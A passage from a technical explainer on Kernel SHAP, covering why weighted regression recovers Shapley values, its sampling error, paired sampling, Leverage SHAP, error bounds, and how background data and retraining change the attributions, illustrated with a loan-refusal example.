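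When A alone is known, the error is $\beta_A - 2$. When B and C are known, it is $\beta_B + \beta_C - 1$. Because the coefficients sum to 7, we can replace $\beta_B + \beta_C$ with $7 - \beta_A$, and the error becomes $6 - \beta_A$. Both errors now involve only A. Doing the same for the other coalitions splits the problem into three separate parts:

- for A: $(\beta_A - 2)^2 + (\beta_A - 6)^2$
- for B: $(\beta_B - 0)^2 + (\beta_B - 4)^2$
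- for C: $(\beta_C - 1)^2 + (\beta_C - 1)^2$

The mean of two numbers has the smallest total squared distance from them. The best coefficients are therefore 4, 2 and 1, which are the Shapley values. They sum to 7, so they already satisfy the constraint.

The two numbers in each pair come from the crude methods in the earlier example, revealing the feature by itself and hiding it from the full set. The totals from those methods, 3 and 11, were too low and too high by the same amount, so averaging them gives the correct total of 7.

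These means don't always sum to the full output. Suppose the model adds 3 more points when all three features are known, which raises the full output to 10. Revealing each feature by itself still raises the output by 2, 0 and 1, but hiding each one now lowers it by 9, 7 and 4. The means are 5.5, 3.5 and 2.5, which sum to 11.5. To make the coefficients sum to 10 with the smallest increase in squared error, the fit subtracts 0.5 from each, leaving 5, 3 and 2. Each feature has gained one of the 3 extra points, as the Shapley value requires.

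Lundberg and Lee describe the intuition behind their theorem as follows. A Shapley value is a difference between two means, and a mean is the solution to a least-squares problem, so it made sense to look for weights that would make a regression produce the Shapley formula.

### Why it works for any number of features

With more features the problem no longer splits into separate parts, but comparing two features at a time keeps the algebra short. The starting point is a solution from Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*. They treat the weights as probabilities. Let $Z$ be a random coalition, written as a list of ones for known features and zeros for hidden ones, and drawn with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel. The empty and full coalitions never come up, since the constraints already deal with them. Now define

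$$A = \mathbb{E}[ZZ^T], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\big[Z\,(v(Z) - v(\varnothing))\big]$$

The entry of the matrix $A$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that features $i$ and $j$ are both known. The entry $b_i$ is the average amount by which the output exceeds the base value, with coalitions that lack $i$ counting as zero. Without the constraint on the sum, the best coefficients would solve $A\beta = b$. With it, the solution is

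$$\beta = A^{-1}(b - \lambda \mathbf{1}), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathbf{1}^T A^{-1} b - v(N) + v(\varnothing)}{\mathbf{1}^T A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The correction $\lambda$ is the same for every feature, so it will cancel when we subtract one feature's equation from another's.

**The matrix.** Every diagonal entry of $A$ is 1/2. A coalition is exactly as likely as its complement, so each feature is known half the time. The other entries all equal some number $c$, because the kernel depends only on size and treats all pairs of features alike. The equation for feature $i$ is therefore

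$$\tfrac{1}{2}\beta_i + c\sum_{k \neq i}\beta_k = b_i - \lambda$$

Subtracting the equation for feature $j$ removes $\lambda$ and the coefficients of all the other features:

$$\big(\tfrac{1}{2} - c\big)(\beta_i - \beta_j) = b_i - b_j$$

So the difference between two coefficients is a rescaled difference between two entries of $b$.

**The entries of $b$.** A coalition that contains both $i$ and $j$ adds the same amount to $b_i$ and $b_j$, and one that contains neither adds nothing to them. The others come in matched pairs. Take any coalition $T$, of size $t$, that contains neither feature, and add $i$ to it or add $j$ to it. The two resulting coalitions have the same size, and so the same probability $p_{t+1}$. Hence

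$$b_i - b_j = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} p_{t+1}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})\big]$$

**The scale.** The factor $\tfrac{1}{2} - c$ is the probability that $i$ is known and $j$ is hidden, which is the sum of $p_{t+1}$ over all the coalitions $T$. For a coalition of size $t+1$, the Shapley kernel simplifies to $1/\big(d\binom{d-2}{t}\big)$. There are $\binom{d-2}{t}$ coalitions $T$ of size $t$, so each size has a total weight of $1/d$, and the $d-1$ possible sizes together have $(d-1)/d$. Dividing one by the other gives

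$$\beta_i - \beta_j = \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \binom{d-2}{t}^{-1}\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})\big]$$

The difference between two features' attributions is the average advantage of adding one feature rather than the other, with every coalition size weighted equally. In the example, adding A gives 2 points more than adding B, whether to the empty coalition or to C. The average is therefore 2, which equals the difference between their attributions of 4 and 2.

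**The Shapley formula.** It remains to check that Shapley values differ by the same amount. The output $v(T \cup \{i\})$ appears twice in the difference $\phi_i - \phi_j$. In $\phi_i$ it is the result of $i$ joining $T$. In $\phi_j$ it is the starting point when $j$ joins $T \cup \{i\}$, so it has a minus sign there, and subtracting $\phi_j$ makes it positive. Its two weights add up to

$$\frac{t!\,(d-t-1)!}{d!} + \frac{(t+1)!\,(d-t-2)!}{d!} = \frac{t!\,(d-t-2)!}{(d-1)!} = \frac{1}{(d-1)\binom{d-2}{t}}$$

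which is the weight in the regression result. The same holds for $v(T \cup \{j\})$ with the opposite sign, while $v(T)$ and $v(T \cup \{i,j\})$ cancel. The regression coefficients therefore have the same differences as the Shapley values and, by the constraint, the same sum. Two lists of numbers with the same differences and the same sum are identical, which proves the theorem.

### Where the weights come from

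The proof confirms that the Shapley kernel works but gives little idea of how anyone would find it. A different proof by Musco and Witter is more helpful here, because it tracks how much each output $v(S)$ contributes to each coefficient. For $\beta_i$ to be an average of marginal contributions, $v(T \cup \{i\})$ and $v(T)$ must enter it in equal and opposite amounts. If coalitions of size $t$ have weight $w_t$, this requires

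$$(d-t-1)\,w_{t+1} = t\,w_t$$

for every size from 1 to $d-2$. The condition fixes each weight relative to the one before it, so the only freedom left is to multiply all of them by the same constant. With ten features, a coalition of two must have 1/8 the weight of a coalition of one, and a coalition of three must have 2/7 the weight of a coalition of two. The table above shows these ratios.

The kernel gives more total weight to the smallest and largest coalitions, even though the Shapley formula treats all sizes equally. The reason comes from the matched pairs in the proof. A coalition helps to separate two features only if it contains exactly one of them, so a coalition of $s$ out of $d$ features does this for $s(d-s)$ pairs. With ten features, that is 9 pairs for a coalition of one and 25 for a coalition of five. The kernel divides by $s(d-s)$, which cancels the advantage of middle-sized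 coalitions.

Musco and Witter's calculation of leverage scores confirms the balance. The leverage of a coalition is how far its fitted value moves when its actual output changes by one point. They prove that a coalition of $s$ of the $d$ features has leverage $1/\binom{d}{s}$, which is 1/10 for each of the ten single-feature coalitions and 1/252 for each coalition of five. The leverages therefore add up to 1 at every size.

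### An older theorem

Game theorists knew this result long before anyone used it to explain models. It is usually credited to *Extremal Principle Solutions of Games in Characteristic Function Form*, by Charnes, Golany and colleagues (1988). According to *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016), Charnes, Golany and colleagues solved the problem for general nonnegative weights and showed that the Shapley value is one of the solutions. M. Keane had solved a closely related problem in 1968, and Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo named the family of solutions "least square values" in 1998, according to *The Least Square Values and the Shapley Value for Cooperative TU Games*.

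Lundberg and Lee write in a footnote that they came across the 1988 formulation while preparing their own paper. They added the link to LIME.

### What LIME's choices give up

LIME minimizes a weighted error plus a penalty $\Omega$ that grows with the complexity of the explanation. The theorem requires squared error, weights given by the Shapley kernel, and no penalty. Linear LIME also uses squared error, but with different weights and a penalty. Lundberg and Lee conclude that the resulting attributions violate local accuracy, consistency or both. Changing the weights in the A, B, C example shows how each violation happens.

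LIME gives more weight to variants close to the original input, so a coalition with nearly everything hidden gets little weight. Suppose, using made-up weights simpler than LIME's own, that the weight doubles with each additional known feature, from 1 for the empty coalition to 8 for the full one, and that the fit doesn't have to match the model exactly for any coalition. The best fit then has an intercept of −1.78 and coefficients of 4.67, 2.67 and 1. It gives −1.78 instead of the base value of 0 when no features are known, and 6.56 instead of the model's output of 7 when all are known. The bars in a chart of these coefficients would not add up to the prediction, so the explanation lacks local accuracy.

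Adding the two exact constraints restores local accuracy, but with the wrong weights the fit loses consistency. If pairs have twice the weight of single features, the constrained fit gives 4.22, 2.22 and 0.56 for A, B and C. These sum to 7, but C gets only 0.56 even though it adds exactly 1 point to every coalition. Without the interaction between A and B, C would get the full point. C's marginal contributions are the same with or without that interaction, so under consistency its attribution should not fall.

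A penalty that keeps an explanation short, for example by setting small coefficients to zero, can similarly distort the attributions even when the weights are right. If it removes C from the constrained fit, A and B get 4.5 and 2.5, so C's point is wrongly credited to them. Covert and Lee note that the standard SHAP software offers a penalty of this kind. An analyst who turns it on can no longer rely on the theorem.

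These differences don't make LIME a worse approximation of the model. Each method finds the linear function with the smallest error under its own weights, and someone who wants a simple model that is accurate near the original input has reason to prefer weights that favor nearby variants. The objection to LIME's choices is that they lose certain properties, so it is only as strong as the case for requiring those properties of an explanation.

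LIME and Kernel SHAP can also hide features differently, which makes them harder to compare on real predictions. LIME sets a hidden word's count to zero in text and replaces a hidden image patch with an average of the neighboring pixels. Both are fixed-baseline value functions, while Kernel SHAP by default averages over background data. If the two tools give an applicant different charts, the regression weights may be only part of the reason.

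### Exact values from a poor fit

In most uses of regression, large errors are a warning that the coefficients describe the data badly. Here the coefficients equal the Shapley values whatever the size of the errors. The linear function for the A, B, C example is wrong on four of the six coalitions that the constraints leave free:

| Known | Model's output | Linear function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
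| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 6 | 6 |
| A and C | 3 | 5 |
| B and C | 1 | 3 |

For the interaction between A and B, the function adds 2 points for each of the two features that is known, although the model adds those points only when both are known.

The mismatch can be much worse. Lundberg and Lee use a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, the first one revealed adds 5 and the second subtracts 3, so each has a Shapley value of 1 when averaged over the two orders. The regression returns the same values, but its linear function gives a patient with only a fever a score of 1, while the model gives 5. Because the attributions are exact Shapley values, this error raises a question about their usefulness that more accurate computation cannot answer.

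Misfit is common in practice, though usually milder than in the A, B, C example. Musco and Witter measured it for models trained on four datasets with between four and twelve features. They divided the linear function's squared error by the squared variation it captures beyond an equal split among the features. The median ratio for each dataset was between 0.27 and 0.40, compared with 1.7 for the A, B, C example. The ratio doesn't affect the answer when the regression includes every coalition, but when Musco and Witter simulated regressions on only a sample of coalitions, all the regression-based estimates they tested became less accurate as the ratio rose.

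## Estimating the values from a sample of coalitions

Evaluating every coalition takes too long for a model with twenty features, so Kernel SHAP evaluates a few thousand of them and fits the linear function to those. The coefficients are therefore estimates of the SHAP values, and another sample would give somewhat different estimates.

### The algorithm in the SHAP library

Most people run Kernel SHAP through the Python library SHAP. Its documentation, together with what Olsen and Jullum found in the code of version 0.46.0, gives the following procedure:

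1. The user supplies background data. The documentation suggests the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference row or a k-means summary of the data for larger ones.
2. The library runs the model on the background data to get the base value, and on the applicant's input to get the prediction. These two numbers set the constraints of the regression.
3. It chooses which coalitions to evaluate. The default budget is $2d + 2048$ coalitions for $d$ features. The library starts with the coalitions of one feature and their complements, then moves on to two features, and so on. It includes every coalition of a size as long as random draws from the remaining budget would produce each of them at least once on average. After that it draws at random from the remaining sizes, choosing first a size and then the members, and adds the complement of nearly every coalition it draws.
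4. It computes the output for each coalition by the marginal rule, which takes one run of the model for every background row.
5. It solves the constrained regression. The sizes included in full keep their Shapley kernel weights. The drawn coalitions share the rest of the weight in proportion to how often each one came up.

Since version 0.47.0, the default settings also keep only the top ten features and set the other attributions to zero, so anyone who wants the plain regression has to turn that option off.

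Suppose the bank's model has twenty features. The default budget is 2,088 coalitions. The library includes all 40 coalitions of one or nineteen features and all 380 of two or eighteen. These 420 coalitions have 45% of the total kernel weight. The 2,280 coalitions of three or seventeen features would exceed the remaining budget, so the library draws the last 1,668 coalitions at random from the 1,048,154 that have between three and seventeen features.

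With 100 background rows, explaining one refusal takes 208,800 runs of the model, about one five-hundredth of the number needed for the exact answer. The documentation defines the budget as the number of times to re-evaluate the model, which is easy to misread because each re-evaluation runs the model on every background row. With a single background row, 2,088 runs would be enough.

A model with few features needs no sampling. Eleven features have 2,046 coalitions apart from the empty and full ones, and the default budget is 2,070, so the regression uses every coalition. Sampling error begins at twelve features, or fewer if the user lowers the budget. Other software has different defaults. The R package *kernelshap* computes exact values for up to eight features and combines enumeration with paired sampling beyond that. Captum's *KernelShap*, a PyTorch version for neural networks, takes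 25 samples by default, which is too few to determine the coefficients when there are several dozen features.

### Sampling error in the three-feature example

In the example with features A, B and C, the SHAP values are 4, 2 and 1. All six coalitions of one or two features have the same kernel weight, so a random draw is equally likely to produce any of them.

Suppose the budget allows only two draws, and they turn out to be A alone and B alone. The model's outputs for these are 2 and 0, so the fit gives A = 2 and B = 0. The coefficients have to sum to 7, which leaves 5 for C. The feature that adds 1 point to every coalition now has the largest attribution, only because the sample didn't include it. Other draws give other answers:

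| Coalitions evaluated | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} and {B} | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| {A} and {C} | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| {B} and {C} | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| {B, C} and {A, C} | 6 | 4 | −3 |
| all six | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Every row sums to 7 because the constraint applies to any sample, however small. Checking that the bars on a chart add up to the prediction therefore reveals nothing about sampling error.

Twelve different samples of two coalitions are each enough to determine the coefficients, and their estimates average exactly 4, 2 and 1, the correct values. In this example, the estimates vary from sample to sample but are unbiased.

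The coalitions in the fourth row are the complements of those in the first. The errors in the first row are −2, −2 and +4, and those in the fourth are +2, +2 and −4. A regression on all four coalitions gives the exact values, 4, 2 and 1. Drawing each coalition together with its complement is called paired sampling.

### Why complements cancel the error

The cancellation is not a coincidence of this example. For any coalition $S$ with complement $\bar S$, each feature is known in exactly one of the two, so the linear function's two values have a fixed sum:

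$$g(S) + g(\bar S) = 2\beta_0 + \sum_{i \in N}\beta_i = v(\varnothing) + v(N)$$

Let $e$ be the error $g(S) - v(S)$ and $\bar e$ the error on the complement. Their sum doesn't depend on the coefficients, because both $g(S) + g(\bar S)$ and $v(S) + v(\bar S)$ are fixed. The pair contributes

$$e^2 + \bar e^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(e + \bar e)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(e - \bar e)^2$$

to the regression, and the coefficients can change only the last term. With paired sampling, the regression therefore fits the differences $v(S) - v(\bar S)$ and nothing else.

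SHAP values match these differences exactly if no interaction involves more than two features. For example, the model adds 4 points when A and B are both known, and the Shapley value gives 2 to each. If both features are in $S$, the model's difference is 4, and so is the linear function's. If both are in $\bar S$, each difference is −4. If one is in $S$ and the other in $\bar S$, neither model output includes the 4 points, and the linear function's two shares cancel. The separate effects of single features match as well. So if a sample has enough different pairs to determine the coefficients, the SHAP values are the only solution that fits the differences without error. For twenty features, the 40 coalitions of one or nineteen features would be enough.

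The match no longer holds when three features interact. Suppose again that the model adds 3 more points when A, B and C are all known, so that the SHAP values are 5, 3 and 2. If A and B are in $S$ and C is in $\bar S$, the model adds the 3 points to neither output. The linear function gives each feature 1 of those points, which adds 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 to the difference between its two outputs. Sampling {A}, {B} and their complements now gives estimates of 5.5, 3.5 and 1. Pairing reduces the error here but doesn't remove it.

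The R package's page on RDocumentation also states that the sampling versions return the same values as the exact ones for models with interactions of order up to two. ModelOriented, which publishes the package, has since removed unpaired sampling from its Kernel SHAP function.

Users can rely on the property only to a limited extent because it concerns interactions in $v$, which need not be the same as interactions in the model. Under the marginal rule, a model without three-way interactions gives a $v$ without them. Under the conditional rule, even a linear model can produce interactions of every order, because each known feature changes what the others imply about the hidden ones. Olsen and Jullum computed conditional SHAP values for a linear model with twenty features. Their best methods needed roughly 2,000 to 300,000 coalitions to reach accuracy they considered satisfactory, depending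 on how strongly the features were correlated.

Every sampled coalition also has to be paired with its complement. Olsen and Jullum found that version 0.46.0 of the SHAP library did not do this for coalitions containing exactly half the features, and they could not tell whether the omission was intentional. It affects only models with an even number of features. In their simulations, adding the missing complements made the estimates clearly more accurate.

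Pairing is wasteful for some models. If a model outputs 1 when at least three of its five features are known and 0 otherwise, a coalition's output determines its complement's, so evaluating both uses half the budget on values that could be found by subtracting from 1. Real models seldom behave this way, judging by how much pairing has helped in experiments.

### Bias and variance

Covert and Lee carried out the first close study of the error in Kernel SHAP. They analyzed its simplest form, in which every coalition is an independent random draw with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel. Because the draws already follow the kernel, each one counts equally in the regression. The exact solution used a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$, both averages over all coalitions. The estimate replaces them with averages over the $n$ coalitions drawn, $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each written as a list of ones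 and zeros:

$$\hat A_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^n z_k z_k^T, \qquad \hat b_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^n z_k\big(v(z_k) - v(\varnothing)\big)$$

$$\hat\beta_n = \hat A_n^{-1}\big(\hat b_n - \hat\lambda_n \mathbf{1}\big)$$

As before, the correction $\hat\lambda_n$ makes the coefficients sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

As the sample grows, $\hat A_n$ and $\hat b_n$ approach $A$ and $b$, so the estimate approaches the SHAP values, which means the estimator is consistent. It is harder to establish whether the estimator is also unbiased, meaning right on average at a fixed sample size, because the formula multiplies the inverse of one random quantity by another.

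The matrix $A$ doesn't depend on the model, so it doesn't need to be estimated. Covert and Lee built a second, provably unbiased estimator that uses the exact $A$ and estimates only $b$. They ran both estimators 250 times on one prediction from a census income dataset and split the average squared error into variance (the spread of the estimates around their own mean) and squared bias (the squared distance of that mean from the true values). Almost all the error was variance. The original estimator had virtually no bias and much lower variance than the unbiased one.

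Using the exact matrix makes the estimates worse because it has no sampling error to offset the error in $\hat b_n$. Suppose income is known in 60% of the draws instead of half. Income's entry in $\hat b_n$ is then probably too large, but so is its entry in $\hat A_n$, and the two errors largely cancel in the original formula. For a model with no interactions, the original estimator has no error once the sample determines the coefficients, while the unbiased one is still noisy.

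The same researchers proposed paired sampling for Kernel SHAP and measured how many samples each version needed to reach the same accuracy on 100 predictions from each of four datasets. The numbers below are multiples of what the original estimator needed with pairing:

| Dataset | Original, unpaired | Unbiased, paired | Unbiased, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 12.74 | 128.60 | 380.63 |
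| Bank marketing | 7.41 | 90.61 | 176.45 |
| German credit | 13.74 | 422.17 | 17,437.44 |
| Breast cancer subtypes | 2.49 | 40.44 | 90.40 |

Without pairing, Kernel SHAP needed between 2.5 and 13.7 times as many samples, and about nine times as many on average. The gain from pairing was smallest on the cancer data, where the model was a logistic regression on 100 genes. The SHAP library already pairs nearly all its draws, so its users are unlikely to see a further ninefold gain.

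The theory supports pairing less strongly than the measurements do. Covert and Lee prove that pairing lowers the variance of the unbiased estimator if $v$ meets a condition that not every $v$ satisfies. For every $v$, they show that pairing doesn't raise the variance of any single entry of the estimate of $b$. They found no comparable condition for the original estimator, which is the one people use.

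### How many coalitions are enough

The variance of the unbiased estimator falls in proportion to $1/n$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many coalitions. Covert and Lee could not prove this for the original estimator, but in their experiments its variance also fell in proportion to $1/n$.

This regularity lets the software calculate an error bar for each attribution. While the main calculation runs, the software solves the regression separately on several small batches of $m$ coalitions each. The variance of an attribution across the batches, multiplied by $m/n$, approximates its variance in the full sample of $n$ coalitions. The square root of this estimate, $\hat\sigma_i$, is the standard error of feature $i$'s attribution, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side.

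The proposed stopping rule compares the largest standard error with the range of the attributions:

$$\max_i \hat\sigma_i < t\,\big(\max_i \hat\beta_i - \min_i \hat\beta_i\big)$$

With $t = 0.01$, the calculation stops when the largest standard error is below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. On the bank's chart, the bars run from −12 to +3, a gap of 15 points, so sampling would stop at a standard error of 0.15. The interval for income would then be about −9.3 to −8.7. If the standard error were still 0.3 after 2,000 coalitions, the forecast from the $1/n$ rule would be 8,000 coalitions in total. In tests, such forecasts tended to be too high early on and became more accurate as the sample grew.

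The rule works better for large attributions than for small ones. Even after the calculation has met the threshold, a feature with an estimate of +0.1 and a standard error of 0.15 could easily have a negative SHAP value, and two features whose estimates differ by 0.2 could be in the wrong order. The interval also reflects only the choice of coalitions. Using a different set of background rows can change the attributions too, and sampling more coalitions does not reduce that change.

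The R package samples coalitions until its standard errors are small enough. The SHAP library's Kernel SHAP instead samples a fixed number of coalitions, and its documentation doesn't mention standard errors among the results. A chart made with its default settings therefore doesn't show whether 2,088 coalitions were enough for that prediction.

### Better weights for the drawn coalitions

Later work has tried to get more accurate estimates from the same number of coalitions. One avoidable source of error is that the SHAP library weights each sampled coalition by how often it was drawn. If one coalition happens to be drawn once and another of the same size three times, the second counts three times as much in the regression, although in theory the two should have equal weight.

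Olsen and Jullum replace the count with its expected value for a coalition that is in the sample. If $p_S$ is the probability of drawing $S$ and the paired procedure makes $L$ draws in total, counting complements, the weight is proportional to

$$\frac{p_S}{1 - (1 - 2p_S)^{L/2}}$$

The denominator is the chance that the pair enters the sample at all. Pollsters similarly give more weight to respondents from groups their survey was less likely to reach. Using the Shapley kernel weights directly would be a mistake because the sampled middle-sized coalitions also have to represent the many that are missing.

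The best version combines these weights with complete pairing and the library's enumeration of small and large coalitions. To reach the same accuracy, it needed 50% to 95% fewer coalitions than unpaired sampling, 25% to 50% fewer than plain paired sampling, and 5% to 50% fewer than the SHAP library's own scheme. The missing complements explain only part of this last reduction. On a wine quality dataset with eleven features, the library's pairing is already complete because the number of features is odd, and the new weights still gave more accurate values.

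All these tests used conditional SHAP values. The method applies equally to marginal ones, but how much it would help there is an open question. Olsen and Jullum list a proof of the estimates' accuracy as future work.

### Leverage SHAP

Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, changes how coalitions are sampled. Kernel SHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their weights in the regression, which Musco and Witter describe as a heuristic choice. Leverage SHAP draws them in proportion to their leverage, as is standard in the theory of sampling for regression. The leverages of all coalitions of a given size sum to 1, so the method chooses each size from 1 to $d-1$ with equal probability, then picks a coalition of that size at random. As a result, it draws middle-sized coalitions more often than Kernel SHAP does. To keep the regression correct, it divides each coalition's kernel weight by the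 probability of including that coalition. It also draws each coalition together with its complement and never evaluates the same coalition twice.

They compared it with exact values on eight datasets, using tree models because Tree SHAP can compute their SHAP values exactly. The error is the squared distance between the estimated and true values, divided by the squared length of the true ones. These are the averages for five of the datasets, with a budget of ten coalitions per feature:

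| Dataset | Features | Plain Kernel SHAP | SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 | 0.0266 | 0.0034 | 0.0003 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.0553 | 0.0093 | 0.0023 |
| Adult | 12 | 0.0673 | 0.0099 | 0.0048 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0604 | 0.0076 | 0.0053 |
| Communities | 101 | 0.1200 | 0.0233 | 0.0156 |

Musco and Witter report that Leverage SHAP reduces the library's error by about half on average. The reduction was around 90% on the California data but only a third on the largest dataset. The library's version pairs each sampled coalition with its complement and includes every coalition of certain sizes. On most of these datasets, it improved on plain Kernel SHAP by more than Leverage SHAP improved on it.

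The samples in this table were also small. Ten coalitions per feature is 120 for the Adult data, where the SHAP library uses 2,072 by default. Someone who keeps the default on a model with a dozen features should see much smaller errors than these, whichever method they use.

### What the guarantees cover

Experiments on eight datasets can't rule out a model on which the estimates are poor. Musco and Witter therefore also prove a bound for Leverage SHAP that holds for every value function. With

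$$m = O\!\left(d\log\frac{d}{\delta} + \frac{d}{\epsilon\delta}\right)$$

coalitions on average, the estimated coefficients have, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a total squared error in the full regression that is at most $1+\epsilon$ times the smallest possible. The $O$ means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. If $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ stay fixed, the required number grows like $d \log d$, so doubling the number of features slightly more than doubles the work. For an exact calculation, a single extra feature doubles it.

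The bound concerns how well the linear function fits the coalitions, which is not what someone reading the chart cares about. A second result converts it into a bound on the attributions themselves:

$$\lVert \hat\phi - \phi \rVert^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

Here $\gamma$ is the misfit ratio from the regression on all coalitions. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.4$, the highest median they measured, the squared error is at most 4% of the squared length of the true values, so the error is at most 20% of the length. The guarantee is weaker when the model has strong interactions. With the ratio of 1.7 from the A, B, C example, the limit rises to 41% of the length.

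Kernel SHAP itself had no such guarantee until Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, showed that it and Leverage SHAP are both cases of one general method and proved bounds for all of them. Their theorem bounds the distance between the estimated and true attributions directly, in the units of the model's output. For Kernel SHAP, that distance is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of coalitions is, in the worst case, of order

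$$\frac{d\log d \cdot R}{\delta\,\epsilon^2} + d\log d\,\log\frac{d}{\delta}$$

where $R$ is the total squared error of the linear function in the full regression. The worst case arises when the misfit is concentrated in middle-sized coalitions, which Kernel SHAP draws less often. If it is concentrated in very small and very large ones, the first term can shrink by a factor of up to about $d$. Leverage SHAP's bound has no $\log d$ in the first term but can't shrink in this way. In theory, then, Kernel SHAP is never worse than Leverage SHAP by more than a logarithmic factor, and for some models it is better. In tests on tabular data, Chen and colleagues found that the different sampling probabilities performed comparably, with leverage sampling somewhat ahead.

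The theorem covers sampling with replacement and a procedure that decides separately for each coalition whether to include it. It doesn't cover paired sampling, which Chen and colleagues examined only in experiments, or the exact mixture of enumeration and sampling that the SHAP library uses. Musco and Witter's proof does cover paired sampling without replacement.

Both results require many more coalitions for high confidence, because $\delta$ is in the denominator. Going from 90% to 99% confidence multiplies the term containing $\delta$ by ten. The bank can't use either result to calculate how many coalitions to evaluate for a particular applicant. The formulas omit constants, and calculating $R$ or $\gamma$ exactly would require evaluating every coalition, which would already give the exact Shapley values. Standard errors measured during the calculation are more useful for deciding when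 to stop.

Under the bounds, the number of sampled coalitions should grow like $d\log d$, where $d$ is the number of features. The SHAP library's default grows more slowly, adding two coalitions per feature. The difference matters little for a loan model with twenty features. Chen and colleagues also explained a classifier of small color photographs, each with 3,072 features. The default would be 8,192 coalitions, fewer than three per feature, but they ran their own estimators with up to 100,000. Someone who wants to explain an image with Kernel SHAP can also sample more coalitions, or group the pixels into a few dozen patches and treat each patch as one feature.

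## Why the same prediction can get different attributions

Even if the bank evaluates every coalition, which removes the error from sampling them, the applicant's chart can change when the bank draws new background rows, retrains its model, corrects a small mistake in the application or starts recording age in bands. Some of the differences in the chart are noise, while others correctly reflect a change in the model or in the comparison. The applicant can't tell which from the chart.

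### A different sample of background data

Under the marginal rule, the SHAP values depend on which background rows the software draws. If the bank's model is linear, the income bar moves by half a point for each change of one thousand in those rows' average income. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20 thousand, the mean of 100 random rows has a standard error of 2 thousand, so the income bar has a standard error of 1 point. It might be −9 in one run and −10 in the next. As with coalitions, halving the standard error takes four times as many rows.

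Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, drew 100 random backgrounds of each size and measured how much the SHAP values varied for a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. With 1,000 rows instead of 100, the variance fell from 153 to 11 for age and from 325 to 23 for platelet count. They used the SHAP library's explainer for neural networks, not Kernel SHAP, and data from a single hospital, so the figures are only a rough guide to other cases.

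Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran Kernel SHAP itself. Their budget of 1,024 coalitions covered every combination of the ten features in one dataset, Give Me Some Credit, so differences between runs on the same trained model came from the background rows. They explained each prediction five times, with 100 new background rows each time. For a neural network called FT-Transformer, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. Choosing the rows with an algorithm designed to match the whole dataset reduced this to 32.0%. The top feature changed much less often on a diabetes dataset, where the usual one came first in about 96% of runs. On the credit data, explanations of confident predictions sometimes varied more than those of borderline ones.

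Repeating the calculation with several backgrounds and reporting the spread would show how much the attributions depend on the choice of background. The software could also estimate a standard error without running the model again, because each marginal SHAP value is an average of the attributions computed against each background row separately. It would keep those separate attributions and divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of rows.

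Another common way to save computation is to summarize the training data with k-means, which replaces groups of similar rows with their centers. The attributions then vary little between runs, but they can differ from those the full data would give. Suppose a model takes off 20 points for more than three missed payments, and half the applicants have none while the other half have six. The average deduction is 10 points. A single center replacing both groups would have three missed payments and no deduction.

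Hwang and colleagues compared k-means and random-row backgrounds with the full training data. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations from k-means were three to eight times as far from the full-data explanations as those from random rows. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from the full-data top three in 89% of cases with k-means and 6% with random rows. Anyone who uses a summary can first compare its explanations with full-data explanations for a few applicants.

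### An equally accurate model

Retraining can change the attributions even when it changes no prediction. In the two-copies example, the second input always equals the first, so the three models below give the same output for every real person. Their marginal SHAP values at (1, 1) are different:

| Model | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $f = x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ | ½ | ½ |

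The training data give no reason to prefer one of these models, so the choice may depend on the random seed. Each row of the table correctly describes its own model. The engineer with two income databases therefore gets a different answer depending on which model is used.

The same numbers would mislead a researcher who wants to know what predicts repayment. The researcher could conclude from the first row that the figure in the second database is irrelevant, although it carries the same information as the figure in the first. Conditional values, or a single value for the pair, would avoid this because they are the same for all three models.

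Equally accurate models can give the same applicant different scores. Their attributions then have to differ, because they add up to different numbers. It makes sense to compare the predictions before interpreting the attributions.

Hwang and colleagues compared the effects of retraining the model and redrawing the background. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on their two smaller datasets, which had fewer than 1,000 people each, while redrawing the background changed them more on the two larger ones, which had about 45,000 each. This fits the idea that models trained on a small dataset can vary more, though four datasets are too few to establish it.

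An analyst can check for this problem by retraining the model several times, keeping the versions with similar accuracy and seeing which attributions persist. These attributions are better evidence about the data than any single chart, but an average over ten models may not describe the one model used to refuse the applicant.

### A small change in the input

How far can an exact SHAP value move when the input changes slightly from $x$ to $x'$? A SHAP value is a weighted average of differences between two coalition outputs, so with the background fixed,

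$$|\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(x')| \le 2\max_S |v_x(S) - v_{x'}(S)|$$

where $v_x(S)$ is the output for coalition $S$ when explaining $x$. If the model's output changes smoothly, a small change in the input can only move the attributions a little.

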